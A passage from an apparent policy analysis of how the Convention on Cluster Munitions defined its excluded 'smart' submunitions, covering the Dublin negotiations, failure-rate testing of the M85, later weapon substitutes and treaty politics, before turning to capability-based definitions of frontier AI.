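- sensors that find a target.

Many delegates suspected that states had chosen these grounds for exclusion to fit their own stockpiles. Britain, for example, wanted to keep the M73, a submunition for rockets fired from helicopters, so it had an interest in excluding direct-fire weapons. It also owned the M85, which has a self-destruct mechanism but had failed about 10 per cent of the time in Lebanon, compared with the advertised 1 per cent.

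Moyes argued against the first three grounds on the basis that a cluster munition is a weapon that spreads explosive force over an area. Nine ordinary grenades in one shell still do this, though on a smaller scale. A self-destruct mechanism matters only after the attack, and direct fire aims the rocket but not the submunitions it releases. Only the use of sensors resolved his objection, because sensors direct each explosion at an object.

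On Thursday 22 May, the fourth day, MacKay gave O'Ceallaigh a text that excluded a munition with "all of the following characteristics": fewer than ten submunitions, each designed to engage a "point target within a pre-defined area", and each with an electronic self-destruction mechanism and an electronic self-deactivating fuze. States had offered a low number of submunitions or a self-destruct mechanism as a sufficient reason to keep a weapon, but the word "all" made each of these only one of several conditions the weapon had to meet. Britain's M85 and M73, Sweden's BK-90 and Spain's MAT-120 did not meet all the conditions.

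Requiring a weapon to have all the listed features makes sense on humanitarian grounds, because no single feature deals with both area effect and duds. The ICRC called this cumulative requirement "essential" in the debate of 26 May. It probably also made agreement easier, because the like-minded got an exclusion in paragraph (c) that covered so few weapons that the teetotallers could accept it.

Good arguments were only part of the reason the stockpiling states gave way. On the first day of the conference, nine retired British commanders published a letter in *The Times* urging their government to give up its cluster munitions. On 21 May the prime minister, Gordon Brown, had his defence ministry reassess Britain's remaining cluster munitions, and a week later he accepted a ban on all of them. Borrie notes that the British delegation had fought very hard for the M73 until then.

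The text caused a crisis among the campaigners too. A banner in their Dublin headquarters read "NO exceptions, NO delays and NO loopholes", and now their own experts were welcoming a text with an exclusion. The experts thought that boycotting the discussion of paragraph (c) would have left it to the states that wanted the widest exclusion. Many campaigners had spent months encouraging governments that opposed any exclusion to hold firm, and they felt that their leaders had conceded too much. Nash then told the consultations that the coalition would "fully support" deleting the paragraph. The coalition therefore publicly opposed any exclusion while its experts worked to make the exclusion as narrow as possible.

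Its negotiators also used the effects reading of the purpose clause to reassure campaigners, although the coalition's published explanation of the definition does not include that reading.

### The weapons behind the wording

The limit on the number of submunitions had the weakest support of the criteria. In the Dublin Diplomatic Conference debate, Spain called it arbitrary, and MacKay's recorded reply did not address the point. The negotiators chose ten as a practical figure, with current and foreseeable technology in mind, and did not derive it from any study of harm. The three weapons that Docherty later identified as covered by the exclusion carry two submunitions each, so a limit of two would also have protected them.

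Norway proposed the lower and upper weight limits. MacKay left them out of his text of 22 May because some delegations seemed confused about their purpose. Norway reintroduced them the following week with an explanatory note. The ICRC supported them because they would stop designers from making up for a limit on the number of submunitions by other means. France supported them because an upper limit would put the heavy submunitions of its APACHE anti-runway missile outside the definition.

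The negotiators replaced "point target" with "single target object" after Morocco complained that "point target" was too vague. Jim Burke, an Irish officer who handled the other definitions, had offered a choice between defining the term and rewording the criterion. The ICRC had favoured wording that would need no further definition.

The two safety features were originally defined more ambitiously. In the Dublin Diplomatic Conference's *Proposal by Norway for the amendment of Article 2* (2008), self-destruction leaves "no unexploded objects behind" and self-deactivation makes a dud "safe to handle", but the final definitions leave out both phrases. Slovakia complained that requiring "electronic" devices was too selective. Spain said that the definition favoured one technology over others, and Costa Rica, which wanted no exclusion at all, supported Spain's remarks. But Spain was also trying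 to save its own submunitions with electronic fuzes from the ban.

British interests shaped two other parts of the definition. The exclusion for air-defence weapons appeared late, apparently to protect Britain's Starstreak missile. Norway called the reference "somewhat peculiar", and several states asked what it covered. The ICRC thought such weapons should have to qualify under paragraph (c) like any others. MacKay replied that nobody had objected when the idea came up in his consultations. Britain also worried that the rules on explosive bomblets would ban its whole helicopter rocket system, including rockets without submunitions, so the negotiators limited "explosive bomblet" to devices that are not self-propelled.

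National interest is easy to find in the definition, but it discredits some parts more than others. A weapon must meet every criterion on the cumulative list to be excluded, so adding one can only narrow the exclusion. If Germany, France and Sweden, whose armies had the shells that qualified, liked the word "electronic" because it denied the exclusion to Spanish and Slovak weapons, the result was unfair to Spain and Slovakia but did no harm to civilians. By contrast, the air-defence exclusion and the 20-kilogram ceiling each take weapons out of the ban whether or not those weapons have sensors and safety features. These two provisions look much more like concessions to particular owners, and the humanitarian case for them is weak.

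These concessions may still have been worth accepting. In return the teetotallers got a ban on the M85 and many other weapons that had seemed out of reach a year earlier. They also defeated proposals to let states keep using banned munitions during a transition period, after nearly 60 statements against them. On 28 May O'Ceallaigh presented a complete text and refused to reopen the definition. Zambia, speaking for the African states, said they were unhappy with parts of the text but would accept the package, and warned they would reconsider if anyone else tried to change it.

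### Who had to prove what

Scholars of the Oslo Process, including some who took part in it, argue that its structure reversed the burden of proof, so that a weapon with explosive submunitions was unacceptable until its owner made a case for it. In the CCW, states generally treated cluster munitions as lawful until someone showed otherwise, and left commanders to weigh military advantage against civilian harm in each attack. To justify a general ban on those terms, critics would have had to show that the harm outweighed the advantage in almost every likely use.

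This describes well what happened to claims about reliability. Owners of the M85 had to defend their figures against evidence from Lebanon and could not. It fits the smart submunitions less well. On 26 May the Democratic Republic of Congo, Jamaica and Laos all asked for proof that excluded weapons would not cause unacceptable harm, and the summary record contains no data offered in reply. Apart from the American shells fired in Iraq in 2003, the smart submunitions had seen little or no combat. Negotiators excluded them from the ban mainly because their design made the two harms seem unlikely, a lower standard than the one the M85 had failed.

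The structure also depended on which states judged the proposed exclusions. Most states represented in Dublin had no cluster munitions, so they could reject an exclusion without losing any military capability. In the CCW, where Russia and the United States could block any decision, negotiators would probably not have agreed on how to fill the same blanks.

The reversal resembles the precautionary principle in environmental law. The 1992 Rio Declaration states that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Stronger versions of the principle require anyone who wants to carry on a risky activity to show that it is reasonably safe. The negotiators faced the same kind of uncertainty, though they did not frame their work in these terms. Governments had collected little data on failure rates after their own attacks,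 and people disagreed about how many duds were tolerable.

A common objection to the strong versions is that nobody can prove the absence of harm. The five features partly avoid this problem because the owner of a shell only has to show that it contains fewer than ten submunitions and the required equipment, not that it will never hurt a civilian.

Under a stricter precautionary approach, based on the effects reading, states would keep a borderline weapon under the ban until they had evidence about its effects, and would review any excluded weapon after its use in combat. Austria and Malta wanted the treaty to require reports on excluded weapons, and Lebanon and the ICRC wanted it to require regular reviews. The Convention as adopted requires no reports on excluded weapons, so a state whose munition has the five features does not have to prove anything else about it.

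## Why a low failure rate was rejected as the test

The negotiators could have replaced the five features with a limit on the share of a weapon's submunitions that fail to explode, usually 1 per cent. Such a limit restricts duds directly and leaves engineers free to choose the design. Germany's draft protocol of 2007 used one. Britain proposed a similar rule, a ban covering only submunitions without a fail-safe mechanism. Even Norway had adopted a 1 per cent limit for its own forces in 2004, and told other governments that the limit applied in any climate or terrain.

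Supporters of a failure-rate test usually pointed to the M85, a submunition that Israel Military Industries had developed because older American types failed often. It is designed to explode on impact, and if it doesn't, a slow-burning charge should set it off 15 seconds after it arms. The company claimed a failure rate below 1 per cent, and British commanders who fired the M85 around Basra in 2003 assumed a rate of 0.74 per cent.

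### Counting duds in Lebanon

In December 2007, the month of the Vienna conference, King, Dullum and Østern published *M85*, which checked these figures against the unexploded submunitions Israeli guns had left in south Lebanon. King was the bomb-disposal expert whom MacKay later consulted in Dublin. Dullum was chief scientist at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, and Østern worked for Norwegian People's Aid, which clears unexploded weapons and campaigned for the ban.

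Israel had not released its firing records, so the researchers had to estimate how many submunitions had fallen at each site. Each shell of the type used carried 49 M85s and left an empty casing and a base unit on the ground. The researchers counted these parts to estimate the number of shells, then multiplied by 49. A clearance team searched the surface and the top 20 centimetres of soil for duds, and the researchers added those that the Lebanese army had already destroyed at known positions.

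They verified 19 sites where M85s had landed, studied six in detail and reached firm figures for three. At one site near the village of Aytarun they counted 19 duds, including one that had killed a goat, from at most 196 submunitions, a failure rate of at least 9.6 per cent. A second site nearby had 17 duds from 147 submunitions (11.5 per cent), and a single shell at Bafliyah had left six from 49 (12.2 per cent). The three sites had 42 duds from 392 submunitions, where a 1 per cent failure rate would have left about four.

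The sample of eight shells is small and biased, because nobody reports a site where everything exploded. But the bias can hardly explain the result, because if submunitions failed independently 1 per cent of the time, a shell would leave six or more duds only about once in 100,000 firings. The estimate was also cautious in one respect, because the researchers left out three other shells at Bafliyah that had opened too low or not at all. Including them raises the rate for the site to 25 per cent.

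### Why the tests looked better

In 2006 the Norwegian army fired 192 shells carrying M85 submunitions from its own stock at a test range in the mountains. Sensors recorded each detonation, and the data were probably as accurate as any army had collected. Of 9,408 submunitions, 104 failed, a rate of 1.11 per cent, roughly a tenth of the rate in Lebanon.

The range was flat and covered with sand and hard gravel, where an impact fuze nearly always works. The self-destruct mechanism was needed only 35 times, and it failed nine times. Without it, the failure rate would have been 1.38 per cent. The test therefore gave very little information about the device that was supposed to make the M85 acceptable.

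The failure rate also depended on the size of the propellant charge. A larger charge makes the shell spin faster, which can damage the fuzes as the submunitions are thrown out. The failure rate was 0.92 per cent with the smaller charge and 1.47 per cent with the larger one, so the same stock would meet a 1 per cent limit with the smaller charge but not the larger one. A treaty would have to specify which result counts, or how to average them. Britain's defence ministry once combined a test result of 2.3 per cent with a set of acceptance tests at 0.74 per cent and reported 1.9 per cent.

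King and colleagues found fuzes crimped by neighbouring submunitions, ribbons torn off in flight, and detonators that had apparently failed, but they did not trace the gap in failure rates between Norway and Lebanon to any one cause. The backup could not prevent most of these failures, because it used the same detonator and started only if the fuze armed. Conditions in Lebanon had also been fairly good, with mostly hard ground, well-kept ammunition and trained crews under little fire. King and colleagues expected worse results from old stock fired into mud or thick vegetation.

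A performance criterion is reliable only to the extent that test conditions match the conditions of use. Evaluations of AI models have the same problem. Submunition tests are hard to make more realistic, because testing in an orchard or a swamp would mean searching it afterwards for live duds, and no programme could cover every combination of soil, weather, firing distance and munition age.

The number of submunitions needed for a test is a further obstacle. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 per cent fail, a tester needs 299 submunitions without a failure, or 473 with one failure. The smaller test is affordable for the M85, because seven shells carry more than 299 submunitions. It would be very expensive for smart submunitions such as those in the BONUS shell. According to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *United States Cluster Munition Ban Policy* (2020), the US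 Army set aside 245 million dollars for 3,379 BONUS shells, or about 72,500 dollars each. Each shell carries two submunitions, so the smaller test would use 150 shells and cost nearly 11 million dollars for one set of conditions. A failure-rate rule would therefore have been hardest to verify for the weapons that the Convention excluded.

### What counts as a failure

Even an agreed test result can yield very different failure rates, depending on which duds are counted. Some manufacturers and governments counted only "hazardous" duds, meaning those whose fuzes had armed. Germany's draft used this measure, and Israel Military Industries claimed a hazardous dud rate of 0.06 per cent for the M85. Only nine of the 104 duds in the Norwegian test had armed, so the rate was 1.11 per cent if all duds were counted and about 0.1 per cent if only hazardous ones were. In Lebanon roughly half the duds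 were armed, which would put the hazardous dud rate near 5 per cent.

The distinction between hazardous and non-hazardous duds makes sense only if unarmed duds are safe. Norwegian scientists put unarmed duds from the test into cement mixers for up to half an hour to imitate rough handling and transport. Of 93 M85s, 18 exploded, though the scientists had expected to confirm that unarmed duds were safe. In separate trials with inert M85s, a single hammer blow could arm the fuze. King and colleagues concluded that all duds are dangerous and that the term "non-hazardous dud" should be dropped.

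American policy has a similar ambiguity. The US Department of Defense's *New Cluster Bomb Policy Aims to Reduce Collateral Damage* (2008) described a standard under which 99 per cent of all bomblets would explode, but the policy memorandum limited unexploded submunitions to 1 per cent "after arming". Read literally, this limit does not count submunitions that never arm, so the M85s in the Norwegian test would have passed easily.

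### Expected duds from 1,000 shells

Human Rights Watch also says that the M396, the Israeli shell that King and colleagues matched to the remains in Lebanon, holds 49 M85s. A thousand such shells release 49,000 submunitions, compared with 2,000 from a thousand BONUS shells. The failure rates for BONUS in the table are assumed to be the same as those for the M85.

| 1,000 shells | Submunitions | Failure rate | Expected duds |
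|---|---|---|---|
| M85, as claimed | 49,000 | 1% | 490 |
| M85, as measured in Lebanon | 49,000 | about 10% | about 4,900 |
| BONUS, if it matched the M85 claim | 2,000 | 1% | 20 |
| BONUS, if it failed as often as the M85 in Lebanon | 2,000 | 10% | 200 |

Even if all 2,000 BONUS submunitions failed, they would leave fewer than half as many duds as the M85 shells would at the failure rate found in Lebanon. To leave as many duds as the M85 shells would at their advertised rate, 24.5 per cent of the BONUS submunitions would have to fail. A shell cannot leave more duds than the number of submunitions it carries, however inaccurate the testing was. Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re-release* (2025), written when the organisation reissued the M85 study, makes the same point with missiles. At a 10 per cent failure rate, 500 missiles with single warheads would leave 50 duds, while 500 missiles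 carrying 950 submunitions each would leave 47,500.

The comparison somewhat favours the smart shell. BONUS attacks individual vehicles, while an M85 shell can also be used against scattered troops, and an army would not necessarily fire equal numbers of each. Each BONUS dud is also much heavier than an M85. Most importantly, the Convention allows up to nine submunitions per shell. A thousand shells with nine each and a 10 per cent failure rate would leave 900 duds, more than the M85 was supposed to leave. The five features don't guarantee a low number of duds, but they limit how bad the result can be, and they address area effect, which a failure rate doesn't measure.

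### The case for a rate

*The United States Should Not Join the Convention on Cluster Munitions* (Groves and Bromund, 2011), a paper for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, defended the failure-rate approach. Its best example is the CBU-105, the bomb with 40 Skeets. According to the manufacturer, the US government had verified after more than 625 tests that at least 99 per cent of the bomb's warheads left no dud. In April 2003 an American bomber dropped two bombs of this family on an Iraqi armoured column and destroyed about two dozen vehicles. Nobody reported duds at the site. The Convention bans this weapon but permits SMArt 155 and BONUS, which, according to the paper, had never been used in combat.

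The complaint about unequal evidence is fair, although a lack of reported duds is much weaker evidence than a search like the one in Lebanon. A failure-rate test also rewards real improvement, which the five features mostly do not. A company that cut the failure rate of a 49-submunition shell from 10 per cent to 1 would spare civilians nine duds in ten, but the shell would stay banned. The M85 did clearly better in Lebanon than the American types, though King and colleagues could not tell how much of this was due to its self-destruct mechanism.

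A rule based on tests rewards good test results, but the M85 shows that these can differ greatly from results in the field. The promise of a low failure rate may also change how soldiers behave. Human Rights Watch investigators concluded that this promise had "lulled" British forces in Iraq into using the M85 with less care.

### The American standard and the failed protocol

The United States applied a failure-rate test to its own cluster munitions. In 2001 Defense Secretary William Cohen required a failure rate of no more than 1 per cent for submunitions approved for production from the 2005 fiscal year. In June 2008, three weeks after the Dublin conference, a later defense secretary, Robert Gates, decided that after 2018 American forces would use only cluster munitions that met this limit. Under his policy, the limit "will not be waived". The Cluster Munition Coalition's *U.S. Out of Step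 with Allies with Hollow "New" Cluster Bomb Policy* (2008) objected to the ten-year delay and to the failure-rate approach itself. But only the CBU-105 met the limit, so the Pentagon would have had to give up more than 99.9 per cent of its stock.

Diplomats meanwhile tried to write a weaker agreement in the CCW, which included the large producers that had stayed away from Dublin. An annex to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Draft Protocol on cluster munitions* (2010) copied the Convention's five features as an exclusion, without the purpose clause. It also permitted several other groups of cluster munitions, including any weapon with no more than 1 per cent unexploded submunitions "across the range of intended operational environments" and any weapon whose submunitions had just one suitable safeguard, such as a self-deactivating feature. Either condition alone would have been enough,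 whereas the Convention requires all five features together. The draft also let states postpone the ban on use for eight years, and then for four more.

The annex did not specify who would measure the failure rate, or how. In the 2011 negotiations, according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, the United States supported an exemption based on the rate stated by the manufacturer. The talks collapsed that November when more than 50 states, most of them members of the Convention, refused to join a consensus. Borrie reports that these states thought the protocol would undermine the standard they had already set. But the protocol would have placed at least some limits on countries that were never going to accept the Convention.

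The United States did not keep its deadline either. Human Rights Watch's *US Embraces Cluster Munitions* (2017) reports that the Pentagon postponed it indefinitely in November 2017, 13 months before it was due to take effect. Inside Defense's *DOD to retain stockpiles of 'relatively safe' cluster munitions* quotes a Pentagon spokesman as saying that giving up the existing weapons would have created "a critical capability gap". An analyst quoted in the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments' *Pentagon Eases Restrictions on Cluster Munitions* thought the 2008 rule had perhaps been too strict, and that the change allowed time to develop better weapons.

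The Pentagon's 2017 policy kept the 1 per cent limit for new purchases but made it one of three ways to qualify. A weapon could also qualify if it had four listed features, including electronic self-destruction and a power source that runs out within 15 minutes, or if the Convention did not prohibit it. The Pentagon accepted design features as a substitute for a measured failure rate, and used the definition in a treaty that the United States had refused to join. The policy's four features concern only duds, and do not limit the number of submunitions or require them to find a target.

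In July 2023 President Biden bypassed the 1 per cent failure-rate limit on exports to send older artillery submunitions to Ukraine. Officials put their failure rate below 2.35 per cent but kept the test data classified. A later edition of Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *United States Cluster Munition Ban Policy* cites historic data showing rates of 6 to 14 per cent for the same types. *NPA's reactions to the US transfer of cluster munitions to Ukraine*, by Norwegian People's Aid, gives an estimate of at least 20 per cent, based on the organisation's own clearance work.

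## How weapon makers and states responded to the definition

The Israeli M999 artillery shell carries nine submunitions, the most that Article 2(2)(c) allows. After Israel's attacks on Lebanon in 2006, the shell's developer, the state-owned company IMI, promised a weapon less dangerous to civilians. The US Army has since adopted the shell as the XM1208. IMI may have chosen nine with the treaty in mind, but published descriptions of the shell give no reason for the number. The shell does not qualify for the exclusion because it lacks at least one of the other required features.

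### The M999 and the XM1208

Target detection is the feature the shell most clearly lacks. Each submunition has a fuze that uses radio waves to measure its height above the ground, as an IMI representative explained in a New York Times report, reposted by Techfeul as *With North Korean Threats Looming, the U.S. Army Pursues Controversial Weapons* (2018). The American version bursts about 1.5 metres up and throws out some 1,200 tungsten fragments, according to an Army brochure quoted by Military Times. The fuze responds to the ground, so the submunition explodes whether it is above a platoon or a market. This suits the purpose of the U.S. Army, whose November 2025 market survey, *PROJECTILE, 155 MILLIMETER*, describes an "area effects" shell for use against "imprecisely located enemies within an area".

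The shell almost certainly fails the weight criterion too. The IMI representative said each submunition was roughly the size and shape of a soda can, which holds about a third of a litre. A submunition of that volume would have to be about as dense as lead to weigh four kilograms, but part of it is explosive and electronics, which are much less dense. Nine four-kilogram submunitions would weigh 36 kilograms, and a whole shell of this calibre weighs only about 47.

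It is harder to tell whether the XM1208 has the two required electronic features. Its submunitions have four backup fuzes, two of them electronic, so they probably have the required self-destruction mechanism. The Army also lists a thermal battery among the shell's components. Such a battery runs only briefly once activated, and a dud might be disarmed when it runs out, but the published descriptions do not confirm this. The ban covers the shell either way because its submunitions lack target detection.

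American engineers followed a different rule, the Pentagon's 1 per cent limit on duds. *Cluster Munition Replacement Technologies (CMRT) S&T Concepts*, a 2016 presentation from ARDEC, the Army's weapons development centre, says the centre sought designs that met Pentagon policy but were "NOT necessarily Oslo compliant". One of its concepts had four submunitions and another about 60. The Convention would ban both because their submunitions don't detect targets.

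The centre's main concern was the fuze. In older American submunitions, the self-destruct device worked only if the earlier steps had worked, much like the backup in the M85. In the new concepts, each mechanism for setting off the charge would work independently. If three such mechanisms each failed one time in ten, all three would fail together one time in a thousand.

Using fewer submunitions also reduces the number of duds. Military Times reports that an older American shell, the M864, carried 72 submunitions and that shells of that generation had failure rates of 2 to 14 per cent, which means between one and ten duds per shell. An XM1208 would leave fewer than one on average even if 10 per cent of its submunitions failed. Fewer duds make the land safer for anyone who later farms it, but do not protect people in the target area during the attack.

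### Elbit's withdrawal and Tomer's contract

Elbit Systems, a private Israeli company, bought IMI in November 2018. Two months later, an Elbit vice president announced that IMI would stop working on cluster munitions. Cluster Munition Monitor's *Israel Cluster Munition Ban Policy* also quotes an October 2020 company statement confirming that Elbit had stopped making and selling the M999 shell "as well as all other munitions that are prohibited under the Convention". Elbit therefore classed the M999 as banned, even though it carries only nine submunitions.

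Israel is not a party to the Convention, so the treaty did not oblige Elbit to do this. The Intercept's *Pentagon Inks Massive $200 Million Deal to Buy Controversial Cluster Weapons* attributes the decision to a backlash from investors in countries that had signed. The definition probably helped, because a fund manager who wants to avoid cluster munitions can check a company's products against a published list of features.

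The pressure worked on Elbit but did not end the programme. In 2018 the Israeli government set up another state-owned arms company, Tomer, with no restriction on making cluster weapons. In September 2025 the Pentagon awarded Tomer a contract, without competition, to produce the XM1208 for three years. The contract is worth 210 million dollars, more than Tomer's total sales of 173 million in a recent year. An Army publication from 2024 also lists Elbit as a production partner for the XM1208, despite its pledge. Elbit did not immediately answer The Intercept's questions.

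The Army intends to buy many more shells. In a market survey, it asked American companies whether they could make 30,000 a year. Army slides published by NDIA, a defence industry association, list an estimated ceiling of $950 million for an XM1208 contract.

Israeli forces may already have fired the M999. In November 2025 The Guardian published photographs of remnants found in Lebanon, and OSMP (2025), an online archive of munition images, also identifies them as an M999. The Guardian reported that Elbit made the shell in 2019, the year Elbit said it was leaving the business. But The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026) quotes a Cluster Munition Monitor researcher as saying the monitor could not independently verify the allegations of Israeli use. Jenzen-Jones told The Intercept that there was no public data on how often the submunitions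 fail in the field.

### What became of the smart shells

Manufacturers and armies have kept the weapons that the exclusion allows. Jenzen-Jones reports that the makers of SMArt 155 had produced more than 20,000 submunitions and planned a new production run from 2024 to refill German stocks. The French-German manufacturer KNDS still offers BONUS. Jenzen-Jones wrote in 2021 that nobody had used either shell in combat, but Ukrainian forces have since fired both at Russian vehicles. Film of burning vehicles shows that the sensors can find armour, but not how many submunitions failed or how often they attacked the wrong object. Measuring the failure rate would require a search of the ground like the one in Lebanon.

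The exclusion has also influenced US purchases. Cluster Munition Monitor's *United States* (2018) records a $71 million contract for 1,250 BONUS shells, or nearly $57,000 each. Programme officials Jagielski and Sarruda (2019) explain in *C-DAEM program maximizes industry innovation to expedite capability to the warfighter* that the Army wanted a quick replacement for its old anti-armour submunitions and that any successor would have to do at least what BONUS does. According to the report reposted by Techfeul, the Army said BONUS complied with Pentagon policy but planned no further tests to verify this. Under the 2017 policy, a weapon with the features listed in the treaty could qualify without a test.

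A weapon can have all five features and still be unreliable. SADARM has all of them, but the US Army cancelled it for poor reliability after spending $266 million. The Army had budgeted for 47,000 shells and got 348 usable ones. The CBU-105 did well in tests but also left duds in combat. Photographs from Yemen in 2015 showed duds from CBU-105s that Saudi aircraft had dropped, and Textron announced the end of production the following year.

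The excluded class has grown a little since Docherty named its three members in 2009. China has developed an artillery shell with two smart submunitions, which Jenzen-Jones thinks the Convention would probably permit if the submunitions can deactivate themselves. The makers of SMArt have also fitted four of its submunitions into a rocket. None of these designs comes close to the limit of nine, so the fear of a lawful shell packed with submunitions has so far not come true. The reasons probably include price and the space that sensors and a heavy warhead take up.

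KNDS has also reused the technology in a weapon that does not need the exclusion. ASDNews' *MATARIS* (2025) describes an anti-armour warhead derived from BONUS for a drone with a range of 100 kilometres. The warhead weighs 2.5 kilograms, less than the minimum for a submunition under paragraph (c). That minimum does not apply because the drone carries a single warhead and releases no submunitions.

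### Replacing submunitions with fragments

A maker can also give up submunitions but keep the area effect. In June 2019, a few months after Elbit renounced cluster munitions, its marketing director for land ammunition presented products to replace what he called "restricted projectiles". *Comprehensive Advanced Artillery Solutions* (Schirding, 2019) describes one of them, the M454, which ejects a single warhead on a parachute. The warhead explodes about three metres above the ground and scatters some 7,000 steel balls. Elbit calculated that infantry in the open would have more than a 75 per cent chance of being killed across 6,400 square metres, compared with 1,250 square metres for a standard shell.

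Article 2(2) of the Convention concerns munitions that release "explosive submunitions", in the plural, and the M454 shell releases one warhead. The natural reading is that the Convention does not cover the shell, because the negotiators were dealing with weapons that scatter explosives. If one warhead were enough and it weighed less than 20 kilograms, the shell would be banned, since it does not detect a target. A warhead that stays inside its shell does not raise this question. ARDEC's 2016 presentation includes such a design, with fragments for use against troops and metal slugs for use against vehicles, and labels it "EXEMPT from all CM policies (OSD and Oslo)", meaning both the Pentagon's policy and the Convention.

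Shells with a single warhead address one of the two harms, unexploded duds, because each shell can leave at most one. But their fragments still kill across a wide area, and Elbit advertised the M454 for that effect.

How much the public gains from removing duds depends on whether duds or attacks cause more casualties, and the figures differ. The Intercept cites more than 24,800 recorded casualties from cluster munitions since the 1960s, three-quarters of them caused by duds and other remnants. On that record, removing the duds would prevent most of the casualties. In 2025, however, attacks caused 89 per cent of recorded casualties. The older figures probably understate casualties from attacks, because few people were counting during those wars, and the 2025 figures exclude people injured later by duds left that year.

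There is some evidence that a ban on submunitions can lead to heavier shelling, as Australia warned in Dublin, and that smart submunitions can reduce it. Two American artillery officers quoted by Jenzen-Jones reported that their division's use of ordinary high-explosive shells doubled as it entered the Baghdad area in 2003, because of concern about duds. They also said that commanders asked for SADARM instead of massed artillery fire to destroy stationary vehicles. This is one division's experience, and it does not show which choice was safer for the people of Baghdad.

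The substitutes are consistent with the Convention's purpose because they leave no unexploded submunitions, which can endanger people for decades. But they exploit a gap in its definition, which covers area effects only when submunitions cause them. The negotiators could hardly have closed that gap, because every artillery shell scatters fragments and a ban on all area effects would have covered most of the world's artillery.

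### Smart submunitions as autonomous weapons

Requiring a submunition to "detect and engage" a target reduces area effect by leaving the choice of target to a machine. The gun crew firing a BONUS shell chooses where and when to fire, but not which vehicle is hit. Nexter (2022), then the shell's French manufacturer, gives a search area of 32,000 square metres for each submunition, or 64,000 for the shell, about nine football pitches. Each submunition searches its area in less than four seconds and fires at the first object that matches its target profile.

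Campaigners want to restrict this kind of machine decision. Docherty, who supported the exclusion as a limited concession in 2009, also works on proposals for a treaty on autonomous weapons. In Just Security (2023), she describes these as weapons that select and engage targets based on sensor processing instead of human input. Many governments favour a treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons that operate without meaningful human control and regulate the others to ensure such control. On this view, people must be able to understand and predict what the weapon will do, and must limit how long and over what area it operates.

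BONUS would have a good chance of falling into the regulated group. It searches an area its users know in advance for the shape and heat of a vehicle, and the search lasts only seconds. It is less clear whether users can predict what it will attack, especially with older smart submunitions that barely distinguish a military truck from a civilian one. Commanders have some control over the result when they know that only tanks are in the area, but much less on a road shared with buses.

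The conflict is greater for a weapon like the M999. To qualify for the exclusion, its submunitions would have to be heavier and use a sensor that picks out an individual target instead of a height sensor. Since the shell is meant mainly for use against troops, that target would often be a person. The ICRC and many campaigners want to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, so a change that made the shell lawful under one treaty could make it unlawful under another. It is also far from clear that civilians would be safer with a submunition that seeks out people than with one that bursts at a fixed height.

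Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in the CCW since 2014 but have not yet agreed on a treaty. The CCW works by consensus, a rule that had blocked a ban on cluster munitions there. By May 2023, 91 countries wanted a legally binding instrument, while Australia, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States were among those that preferred voluntary measures. That month's meeting agreed on little beyond the principle that nobody may use a weapon that cannot be used lawfully. Docherty argued for moving the talks elsewhere, as Norway had done for cluster munitions in 2006. The CCW's members instead kept the consensus rule and asked their expert group to work out elements of an instrument in time for a review conference in 2026.

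Self-deactivation makes a dud less likely to explode when someone handles it, but this also makes the dud easier to collect and reuse. Jenzen-Jones reports that Jabhat al-Nusra, an armed group in Syria, issued video guidance on the value of repurposing unexploded submunitions, including Russian smart ones. A farmer who finds a self-deactivated dud is in less danger, but soldiers or civilians may later face a homemade bomb containing its warhead.

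### Non-parties and Lithuania's exit

Most recent use of cluster munitions has little to do with how Article 2 defines them. Human Rights Watch reports that Iran fired them repeatedly into Israel in 2026 and that Thailand used them in Cambodia during the 2025 border conflict. Neither country is a party to the convention, so a better definition would not have bound them.

Armed groups are another gap in the Convention's coverage. Human Rights Watch (2026) concluded that Hezbollah fired cluster munitions into the Israeli town of Metula on 4 and 15 March 2026, though Hezbollah denied having any. A police photograph from the first attack appears to show a submunition from a rocket that reportedly carries between 45 and 56 of them, far above the Convention's limit. Lebanon is a party to the Convention, but the treaty does not formally bind Hezbollah. Mali is also a party, and investigators could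 not establish who used cluster munitions in the north of the country in May 2026.

The definition has worked well among the convention's parties. Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), a German summary of that year's Cluster Munition Monitor, records that 42 parties have destroyed all the stocks they declared, a total of 1.49 million cluster munitions containing 179 million submunitions. This is strong evidence that governments can apply the feature list to real stockpiles, but weaker evidence about deliberate evasion, because most parties have not fought a major war since they joined.

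The hardest current case involving a party to the convention concerns transfer. In August 2026 the US State Department told Congress about a plan to send nearly 50,000 American-made cluster munitions from Türkiye to Ukraine through Turkish, American and Bulgarian companies. Bulgaria is a party, so its government has to consider the bans on transfer and assistance, but there is no doubt that the weapons are cluster munitions.

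Support outside the treaty has weakened too. In December 2025 the United States voted for the first time against the annual UN resolution that backs the Convention. Russia cast the only other vote against it, while 138 states voted in favour, including 25 that are not parties to the Convention.

Lithuania's withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025 (The Intercept wrongly dates it to 2014). JURIST's *Human Rights Watch calls on nations to strengthen cluster munitions ban* reports that 47 countries condemned it. Lithuania left when several eastern European countries feared a war with Russia. The treaty already allowed it to buy SMArt 155 and BONUS, so it presumably wanted at least the option of having weapons that the exclusion does not cover. A wider exclusion might have kept Lithuania in the treaty, but it would have permitted some of the weapons that the negotiators in Dublin had set out to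 ban.

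## Defining frontier AI by capability, and why the line moves

A capability-based definition can cover different systems over time even if its wording stays the same. How its coverage changes depends on whether it compares models with one another or names a particular ability.

### Relative and absolute definitions

Some definitions cover models close to the best of their day, so a model's status depends on what other models exist. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms "all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months". The comparison can use ordinary benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, or assessments of high-risk abilities. The forum, a nonprofit that AI companies fund to work on safety and security, uses this definition for its own membership. It set the threshold below the latest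 models so that more companies could contribute to its work.

The one-year limit that Brundage and colleagues propose for audits is similar. To be covered, a model or system must be "no more than a year behind the state-of-the-art", judged by its scores on a wide range of benchmarks. They say the main difference is that they include systems as well as models. A system is a model plus the software around it, such as a program that lets the model search the web or run code.

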